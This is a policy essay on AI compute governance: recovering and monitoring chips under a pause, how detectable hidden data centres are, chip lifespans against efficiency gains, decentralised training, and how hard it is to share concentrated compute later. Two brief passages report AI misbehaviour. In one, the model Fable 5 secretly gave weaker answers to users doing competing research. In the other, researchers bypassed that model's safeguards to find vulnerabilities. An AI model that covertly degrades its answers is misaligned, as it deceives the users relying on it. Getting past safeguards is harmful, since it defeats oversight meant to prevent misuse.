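Most owners who run an ordinary business, with staff, accounts and electricity bills, will comply with a legal duty to report if it is backed by penalties. Scher and colleagues would add incentives. Governments could buy chips outright, subsidise electricity for owners who move theirs to monitored sites, and buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a million chips would cost around $31 billion, only about twice what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI for a year of rented compute.

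Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary scheme because some owners would refuse, and China and the United States would each suspect the other of holding chips back. They also argue against registering only new chips, even though new production soon outweighs the existing stock, because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

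### Searching for undeclared sites

Once chips have been declared, authorities have to look for the undeclared ones. They can use satellite images, electricity records, informants and the accounts of companies that supply data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Preventing misuse of monitored chips and tracking new ones also get more expensive, but authorities know where to begin, because the monitored chips are in known buildings and the new ones come from a few factories. If authorities can track new chips, the search for old ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts.

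They conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts, but much less detectable below that size. The figure comes from a test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

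Four sites are too few to establish the detection limit. The largest had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between that size and 10 megawatts, and the program might have recognised many of them. On the other hand, searching a country for data centres is harder than recognising one in a picture, because even a low rate of false alarms would send inspectors to many ordinary buildings. The limit is also measured in power, and newer chips do more computation per watt. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a site drawing 10 megawatts would hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

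Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", though they call this range very uncertain. They also leave out law, commercial interests and national sovereignty, any of which could prevent a search that is technically possible.

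Other researchers also expect smaller clusters to be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using suppliers' records and infrared images to choose sites for inspection, but warns that these methods would work poorly against careful concealment and against training spread over many small clusters.

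The number of places to check also rises steeply as chips spread to smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Authorities could visit every site above 10 megawatts within months. To cover those above 0.1 megawatts, they would have to visit tens of thousands, and they would still miss any chips in buildings that nobody has identified as data centres.

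Whether detection down to 10,000 H100-equivalents is good enough depends on the limit set on training compute. If each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a cluster needs about 80 H100s to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a year, 800 to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, 8,000 to reach 10<sup>26</sup> and 80,000 to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>. Satellite images would show every site that could exceed a 10<sup>27</sup> limit alone within a year, unless someone hid it well, but would miss most of the sites that could exceed a 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

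Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for someone who wants a low limit on training. Scher and colleagues chose 10<sup>24</sup> because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. If their caution is right, a few hundred chips in the wrong hands could be enough to train a dangerous model, and finding all such clusters could take years. A government could let thousands of universities and small firms own chips if 10<sup>27</sup> is safe enough for now, because it could still find the clusters large enough to exceed that limit.

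### Inspecting, moving and switching off

Inspection needs little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. Most of the more technical methods it reviews need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart recommend that authorities focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

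According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet or Russian inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons. If a million chips were spread across clusters of 1,000, inspectors would have to cover 1,000 sites, somewhat more than the nuclear agency monitors today. In clusters of 100, they would have to cover 10,000 sites, about 14 times as many as the agency, until the chips had moved to larger sites. National police and regulators would do most of the inspecting, as they already do for restaurants and factories, but foreign inspectors would still have to check that they had done it honestly.

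Once inspectors control a site, stopping its chips is straightforward. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place. Moving small clusters while keeping them in use is slower. A million H100s draw about a gigawatt, so rehousing them would take almost as much electrical capacity as Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's catalogue. Few countries have that much to spare. Authorities in a hurry could keep the chips in guarded storage until there was room for them, but owners would then have less reason to declare them.

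The greatest obstacle is a government that refuses to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and would allow military strikes if a state kept working towards superintelligence after everything else had failed. A country can therefore make its chips very hard to recover by keeping them, even when everyone knows where they are. Gathering chips from many owners in one cooperative country is a large administrative task, but gathering them from many countries depends on agreements that those countries may never reach.

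Gathering only some of the chips can still slow a forbidden project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the same draft treaty and accepts that violators might keep small secret data centres and discover better training methods there. Inspectors at the largest sites would stop them from using those methods there. A project limited to the ungathered chips would be delayed by years or only by weeks, depending on how many chips it had and how much compute it needed.

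### Two earlier recoveries

Governments have tried to recover other dangerous goods after handing them out or allowing their sale. From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, to research reactors in dozens of countries. In 1978 the United States began helping reactors switch to fuel unsuitable for weapons. In 1996 it opened a long-term programme to take back its own fuel, and a joint effort to return Russian-supplied fuel followed in 2002. By the early 2020s, the US government had, by its own count, helped to remove or dispose of more than 7,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. More than 30 countries had given up all their highly enriched uranium.

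That was a success, but it was incomplete and took decades, even though governments knew where the reactors were and most operators cooperated. In 2004 the inspector general of the US Department of Energy found that the department was likely to recover only about half of the 5,200 kilograms covered by its return programme. The department was making no effort to recover another 12,300 kilograms that it had sent abroad. Progress was slow partly because operators wanted replacement fuel before they gave up what they had. Chip owners would probably want access to compute elsewhere before they gave up their chips.

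Australia moved much faster. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, its governments banned most self-loading rifles and shotguns and paid owners to hand them in. In the year to September 1997 they collected about 640,000 guns, commonly estimated at about a fifth of all guns in the country. Several states had never registered rifles and shotguns, so nobody knows what share of the banned guns owners handed in. Almost twenty years later, the national criminal intelligence agency estimated that at least 260,000 illegal guns were still in circulation.

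The cases suggest that a determined government can collect a great deal from private owners within a year, but that collecting the rest can take decades. Collecting only some of the guns was still worthwhile, because nobody can fire a gun that has been removed, but recovering only some of the chips helps a pause much less.

Chips are easier to recover than guns in some respects. They have serial numbers, and a cluster large enough to matter costs far more than a rifle and uses electricity whenever it is running. Most owners bought their chips to make money, so compensation should persuade many of them to give them up. But a pause would make unmonitored chips more valuable to anyone who wanted to break it, and those buyers could offer owners much more than a government would. New chips also enter the market much faster than guns or reactor fuel did, so a recovery as slow as the ones for guns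 or reactor fuel would fail unless authorities controlled new production from the start. Chips that are never recovered do become less useful within years, as they wear out and newer ones outperform them, whereas a stored rifle may work for half a century.

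## How long scattered chips remain a concern

Chips have a limited life, so one objection to premise 3 is that a government that has lost track of some chips may only need to take control of the factories and wait. As old chips drop out of use and new ones go to monitored sites, the government would again control nearly all compute after a few years. The objection is right that the untracked chips would become a small share of compute, but it doesn't account for how much more people may learn to do with the ones that survive.

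### How long the chips last

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke disputes the widely repeated claim that AI chips last three years at most under heavy use. He traced the claim to a post on X quoting an anonymous Google architect, probably from a paid interview. He found better evidence in the records of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In the best-cooled part of its cabinets, over 95% of the graphics processors survived three years. Six-year survival there ranged from over 60% to above 90%, depending on a processor's position.

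Company statements also point to long lives. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. According to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), Nvidia's finance chief told investors that chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. But these companies own or sell chips, so they benefit if people think chips last. Knowing that some old chips are still in service also doesn't tell us how many have failed.

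Newer chips run hotter and seem to fail more often. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If all these failures were permanent, 22% to 46% of the hardware would be gone after a year.

Most failures are not permanent. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total if each server held eight chips. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, yet the job ran productively 95% to 97% of the time. Someone hiding chips would lose more of them than a cloud company does because they couldn't send them back to the manufacturer, though they could take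 some spare parts from broken machines. A loss of 20% a year is a reasonable middle estimate, with 9% and 46% as low and high cases.

Chips can also become obsolete while they still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that a data centre with a fixed power supply earns more by giving that power to newer chips, which do more work per watt. Goedecke's example is Nvidia's B100, which reportedly uses twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work.

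Obsolescence matters less for a pause, because owners replace old chips only if they can buy newer ones. A pause that controlled production would cut off unmonitored buyers, who would then have good reason to keep running the chips they had. Before a pause, obsolescence may even spread chips further, because a hyperscaler that upgrades can sell its old chips to smaller buyers. Fortune (2025) reported "insatiable" demand in China, which has fewer and lower-quality AI chips than the United States.

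### Regaining a share by controlling new production

Control over AI chips is easiest to take back at the factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, under which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. Manufacturers would sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would keep auditors in the factories. The post calls this part easy because all the companies that design or make AI chips are in the two countries or in places that depend on them.

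Suppose authorities had taken control of all new production at the end of 2025, with 1 million H100-equivalents still untracked, or 5% of the world's 20 million. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 300 million after three years. The untracked chips would then be about 0.3% of the total, even if none had failed.

That result is reassuring if the danger depends on how much compute a group has relative to others, since a group with 0.3% of the world's compute could hardly overpower everyone else or run a larger AI workforce than its rivals. It is much less reassuring if the danger comes from someone training a particular kind of model, because a million H100s can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three days, however many other chips exist.

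The untracked stock also shrinks only if fewer chips are added to it than fail. At a failure rate of 20% a year, a stock of a million chips would lose 200,000 in the first year. If manufacturers make 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a leak of less than 1% of them would replace that loss. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had taken about 3% of the world's AI compute to China by the end of 2025. To shrink the stock, factory controls would therefore have to be several times tighter than export controls have been.

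### Failing chips and improving algorithms

Because algorithms and data keep improving, a shrinking stock of chips can become more useful. If N chips have scattered, a fraction d of them fails each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, then their effective capacity after t years is

N(1 − d)<sup>t</sup>a<sup>t</sup>

Effective capacity is the number of chips that would be needed to do the same work with the methods of year zero. If d is 20% and methods don't improve (a = 1), effective capacity halves in about three years. If a = 3, it grows 2.4-fold every year. It stays constant when a = 1/(1 − d), which is 1.25 for a 20% loss. The table shows the effective capacity of 1 million H100-equivalents after three years.

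| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Effective capacity, 9% lost a year | 20% lost a year | 46% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 750,000 | 510,000 | 160,000 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 million | 1 million | 310,000 |
| 2 | 6 million | 4.1 million | 1.3 million |
| 3 | 20 million | 14 million | 4.3 million |
| 10 | 750 million | 510 million | 160 million |

How long the chips last matters much less than how fast research makes them more useful. Raising the failure rate from the lowest value to the highest cuts the result nearly fivefold, while raising the efficiency gain from none to threefold a year increases it 27-fold. Waiting for scattered chips to wear out can therefore work only if a pause also slows that research.

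Whether the owners of a small stock of chips ever catch up with the largest developers depends on how one measures capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better algorithms and hardware. The paper proves that the gap eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of a fixed set of tasks completed. On most measures without a limit, such as the length of the longest task a model can finish, the gap persists.

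Their result helps separate two kinds of danger. The ability to carry out one specific attack has an upper limit, since a model that always succeeds can't improve further. Owners of scattered chips could eventually reach that limit even if the leaders stayed far ahead. But their computing budget shrinks rather than staying constant, because they lose chips and can't buy new ones, so they would reach it only if efficiency improved faster than the chips failed. The ability to outcompete the leading developers has no such limit, and owners of scattered chips would keep falling behind.

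### How fast efficiency improves

Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. Researchers usually get such figures by working out how much less compute later models needed to reach the same score as earlier ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several earlier measurements, including one based on the falling price of running models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a study from 2024. The figure of 60 comes from Barnett's own institute, MIRI, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models of 2023 to 2025 that needed the least compute for their level of capability.

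*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead measures individual innovations in experiments on small models and extrapolates to larger ones. Epoch AI's informal essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work and adds a best guess.

| Source | Yearly gain (a) | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2, for training runs of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | None |
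| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5 to 3.2 in three of the measurements it pools | 1.5 to 6.8 for the highest |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | None |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 by its main method, 10 by direct comparison | 2 to 50, and 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 measured, 20 as an overall expectation | 2 to 200 |

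The estimates differ partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers have only a few models to compare. MIRI's results range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the upper figure from about 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. He still thought the method was unreliable, but his own forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold gain.

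Every central estimate in the table is above the break-even value, even the value of about 1.9 for chips that fail at 46% a year. If research continues at anything like its recent pace, scattered chips become more dangerous with time.

A pause would probably change that pace, though. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a capability that some model already has. Developers can do this with little compute by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The catch-up rate therefore applies only if a dangerous model already exists and its outputs are available. Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let anyone go beyond the existing frontier with the same compute. Someone with hidden chips who wants a model more capable than any that exists would have to rely on slower kinds of progress.

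Part of the measured progress also came from making models larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the most important innovations help large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier study put the total gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, but for runs of only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP the gain might have been about 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. A million scattered chips can do far larger runs than that, so their owners would already have most of the benefit of past innovations. But this source of further gains would end if nobody were allowed to train larger models. The evidence for this effect is limited, because the largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and the conclusions are extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup>.

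Much of the rest may come from better data, which a limit on training compute wouldn't stop. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research if they wanted a pause to last more than a few months. They could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This might be feasible at first because few people can advance the frontier. But some researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and AI systems that do research themselves would make rules for human researchers much less effective.

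If 20% of chips fail each year, research progress would have to slow to about a fifth of its present rate to bring a down from 3 to the break-even value of 1.25. If a is 10 today, progress would have to slow to about a tenth of its present rate.

The same figures can be used to estimate how much time a government gains by keeping chips concentrated. If only a tenth as many chips scatter and 20% fail each year, the smaller stock reaches any given effective capacity about 2.6 years later than the larger one would when a = 3, and about 13 months later when a = 10. If research slows below the break-even rate, the smaller stock may never reach the dangerous level. Rapid progress makes scattered chips more dangerous, but it also makes preventing their spread less valuable unless something slows the research too.

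Plan A has the same problem with the chips it would miss. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If effective capacity grew 2.4-fold a year, that 1.5% would match the whole original stock in under five years. The longer estimate presumably depends on the secret project progressing slowly with so little compute and learning little from research elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten warns that such agreements become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on hardware a university might own.

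### Training across many sites

The model treats scattered chips as if someone could use them all together, but they may be in hundreds of buildings with slow connections between them. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the AI model and processes its own part of a batch of data. The groups then combine their changes to the weights before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, over a home internet connection, a model with 671 billion weights would need about eight days to exchange changes after each batch and about 5,000 years to finish training.

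Researchers have found ways for sites to exchange much less data during training. In a method called DiLoCo, each site works through up to 500 batches before combining its changes with the others. Sites can also round the numbers they send or send only the largest changes. Another approach splits the model's layers between machines, so that no machine has to hold the whole model.

These shortcuts make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single one. By the same rough rule, a million chips spread over 1,000 sites would be equivalent to about 260,000 in one place. If efficiency tripled each year, it would make up for this loss in about 18 months, even with 20% of the chips failing annually.

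Public projects have now trained working models on scattered chips. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that anyone with suitable hardware could help train over the internet. Its training used more compute than any earlier project of the kind, and it performed competitively with models trained in data centres. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. The model learned almost as well as a centrally trained version.

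These runs are all tiny by frontier standards. The *Agora* run took about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text. About 20 H100s could have done that in the same time. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as Grok 4. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* still put the largest at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

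Training runs over the internet are still smaller than frontier runs, but the gap has been closing. Epoch AI estimates that internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade, because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, would have needed 100 days at its peak to perform 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about enough for a leading model of the previous generation. Plan A estimates that one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, so ordinary devices add little.

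But a shortage of chips is holding these projects back. Epoch AI thinks their methods could probably work at frontier scale. A state or company that had hidden 100,000 H100s in 100 buildings would start with about 5,000 times the compute that *Agora*'s volunteers supplied, and would not have to persuade strangers to join. The small size of today's volunteer runs is therefore weak evidence that scattered AI chips are harmless.

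In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for training by a community with nobody in charge. Large companies already do distributed training. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, for example, were trained across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

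Kryś and colleagues expect the large companies to keep their lead. These companies can quickly adopt any useful method the communities invent, and they can afford the fast memory that accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, likewise suspects that centralised training will always be better because it needs less communication. He was discussing a test on a 107-billion-weight model, in which the low-communication method did somewhat worse than ordinary training.

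They are probably right about a race in which everyone keeps going. In a pause, the large companies stop, and their lead no longer protects anyone from a violator who continues. The risk then depends on whether scattered chips can reach the prohibited level. Barnett suggests that authorities limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have and ask internet providers to look for traffic between sites, but he doubts that looking for traffic would catch a skilled violator. In one 2024 run, the sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think a violator could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern.

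### Running models that already exist

Scattered chips matter most once someone has released or stolen a dangerous model, because each copy needs so few chips to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Waiting for chips to fail would help little. If 20% failed each year, about 107,000 out of a million would still work after ten years, enough to run more than 3,000 copies of a model that needs 30 chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on leading benchmarks has been falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because of better hardware.

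The number of chips still limits what people can do with such a model. Kryś and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights doesn't by itself give everyone its full power, because running it at scale takes specialised chips that most people can't afford and that are usually in large data centres. A single copy might be enough to help someone plan an attack, but doing the work of thousands of researchers would take thousands of copies, and so a large stock of chips.

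Many copies could also make the remaining chips more useful. Barnett warns that just running models able to do AI research could make algorithms more efficient, without any large training run. The chips' owners could also improve an existing model by having it attempt many problems and training it on the successful attempts. Most of the compute goes into running the model, which separate sites can do independently. In one such project, INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. A limit on large training runs could miss this work entirely, and those doing it would need neither a large data centre nor new chips.

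## Opening up concentrated compute later

Premise 4 is that governments, or the holders themselves, can open up concentrated chips whenever they want. Much of this is physically true. A chip works equally well for any owner, and a company with a million chips in a few buildings can let someone else use them without anyone having to search for the chips or negotiate a treaty. But it is doubtful whether the holders would agree to share and, if they refused, whether anyone could make them.

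### Five ways to share

The company holding the compute can rent out access, reserve some capacity for public use, or hand over chips it already has. Chip makers can sell their new chips to other buyers, and a government can break up the company. The times in the table start from a firm decision to share. They are rough judgements, except for the nine years, which is how long it took to break up the American telephone company AT&T.

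| Form | Time needed | Who must agree | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting access | Days or weeks, if chips are free | Owner and customer | Yes, within hours |
| Reserving capacity for public use | Weeks or months | Owner and a public body, or a legislature | Yes, unless a law or long contract forbids it |
| Redirecting new chips | Months for delivery, longer if buyers need new sites | Chip makers, or a government with power over their sales | Not the delivered chips, though it may win back later orders |
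| Transferring existing chips | Weeks on paper, months if the chips move | Owner, or a legislature and courts if it refuses | Easily if they stay in its buildings, hardly at all if they move |
| Dividing a company | About nine years for AT&T | Prosecutors, courts and usually the company | Slowly, through mergers |

Renting compute is quick because no hardware has to move, but the owner sets the terms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes an example of such terms in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how customers could use it to build competing language models. At first it also weakened the model's answers to users it had detected doing such research, without telling them. After protests it began telling them, but it kept the restriction. A cloud company could put a similar clause in its chip rental contracts, so that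 customers could use the compute for anything except catching up with the leading AI developers.

Reserved capacity is more dependable if the contract states an amount and a term. In June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, but its announcement gave neither. Anthropic also rents most of its chips, so it can keep that promise only while its suppliers meet their commitments.

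Redirecting new chips could reduce the hyperscalers' share quickly because the total stock is growing so fast. They held about 14 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If manufacturers added 30 million in 2026 and the hyperscalers received half of their usual 71%, their share would fall to about 50% in one year, even if they kept every chip they already had. The other buyers would need space for an extra 10.7 million H100-equivalents, which would draw about 9 gigawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2. If they rented that space from a hyperscaler, it could still switch their chips off.

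The US Commerce Department can already block some sales almost at once by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement under export rules. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about sales to China. But forbidding Nvidia to supply one buyer doesn't oblige it to supply another. The rules also cover exports, so they give the department no obvious way to limit what Nvidia sells to Amazon for use in the United States.

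A government could also buy or seize existing chips and leave them running where they are. This would require no new buildings, but the old owner would still control the power supply and the network. Until the government moved the chips or took over the site, the old owner could change its mind and cut them off.

The quickest ways to share compute are therefore mostly the easiest for the holder to reverse. Redirecting new chips comes closest to being both fast and lasting, but the new owners would need more chips every year or two to avoid falling behind again.

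### The commitment problem

People who want compute to stay concentrated "for now" are relying on someone to share it later. Whoever promises to share it will have to keep that promise even when they would gain by breaking it. This commitment problem can arise even when the promise is sincere.

Suppose a company promises to give half of its chips to a public body in five years. When the time comes, it will compare what those chips earn with the consequences of keeping them, such as a fine, a lawsuit and angry customers. If the chips earned $15 billion a year, the most that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a $10 billion fine would equal only eight months of that income, and the company would profit from any court case that delayed the transfer for longer.

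A bigger fine would help only if someone could still collect it. As compute becomes more valuable, the company has more to lose by sharing it and more money to resist anyone who tries to punish it. A government that holds the chips itself has even less reason to keep its word, because there may be nobody who can fine it.

Owners of scattered chips are also tempted to keep them when a government asks for them back. Gathering the chips is difficult because there are so many owners, but a university with a hundred chips can't hold out for long against a determined state. A company with millions might, which is why concentrated compute is difficult to open up.

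### Competition and law as ways to hold a leader to its word

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The founders of a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. They could also require the project to be open about its capabilities and forbid it to lobby politicians. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that these checks on its power would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse than checks that competition imposes.

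When several projects compete, each has to sell good products to keep its customers, so no official needs to force it to. A project without rivals would share only while someone made it follow the rules, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power. They call their essay a rough research note and are very unsure of its conclusion that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

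This argument gives premise 4 some support at present when applied to chips. The hyperscalers compete for customers, so a customer that Microsoft turns away may be able to go to Amazon or Google. But competition encourages them only to rent out their chips, not to give them away, so lasting transfers would still need a government's help. And if one company got far enough ahead, it might earn more by using all its chips itself than by renting any of them out.

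The best reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that law and outside ownership can bind a compute holder with no rivals, though some laws bind more firmly than others. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) argues that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made", and that Congress should pass legislation to bind later administrations. It concedes that a statute can't stop a future administration from acting differently, but it would at least give courts a clear standard to enforce.

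Outside owners may not need a court. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a joint project in which the United States has 52% of the votes but major decisions need two-thirds. Half of the project's compute would be in other founding countries, which would still have those chips on their territory if the United States broke the agreement. The essay also proposes that every founding member should be able to shut down the data centres, but says the United States might not accept this. The other parties have to secure such restraints early, because a holder of compute that has become strong enough to need them may be able to refuse them.

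Hadshar and Davidson think rules could restrain a leading project. They suggest outside oversight, cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and compulsory sales of older models' weights to competitors. They think the risk of one project gaining a decisive advantage could be very low if governments applied such measures well. But they doubt the rules would survive unless rivals or independent authorities had both a reason and the power to defend them.

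### The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

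According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used the same kind of letter it had sent to Nvidia, though he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

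Restoring access took longer. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models.

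The case supports premise 4 on speed. One government department got a very valuable company to withdraw its best products in an evening, without a vote in Congress or a court hearing. Customers had Fable 5 back within a day of the two sides settling their dispute.

The dispute offers almost no evidence about willingness to give up compute. Anthropic wanted to restore access because it makes money by selling it, and the government was blocking it. Rozenshtein notes that both sides wanted a quick end to the dispute, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. No chips changed owners, and nobody asked Anthropic to share anything it wanted to keep. A proper test would be something like ordering Amazon to hand half a million chips to a competitor against its will.

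Competition may have helped reopen access. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. If Cody is right, a ban on the only model of its kind might have lasted longer. But the two sides negotiated in private, and the letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's new commitments, so it is unclear how much competition mattered.

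OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, offering GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. A government that can restore access so quickly can also choose who gets it. Adam Conner warns in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that officials could use such a system to give one political party early access to a new model before an election. By October the administration still had not published its rules, and Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models they covered.

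Cutting off access may also lead others to look for compute and models of their own. Ng writes that the June order started discussions in many capitals about securing AI that no one else could switch off. He compares the order to the American restrictions on chip sales, after which China put much more effort into making its own chips. A government that keeps compute concentrated to control it may therefore encourage compute to spread each time it uses that control.

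### The GPS signal

GPS, the satellite navigation system built by the US military, is a clear case of a holder choosing to open something up. From March 1990 the government made the civilian signal less accurate for national security reasons, a practice called Selective Availability. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government briefing from 2000, explains that the practice altered the satellites' clock signals and the orbital data they broadcast. Military receivers could remove the errors, but civilian positions could be wrong by about 100 metres.

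President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, the change took effect on all the satellites at once, a few minutes after midnight. Existing receivers became up to ten times more accurate without modification.

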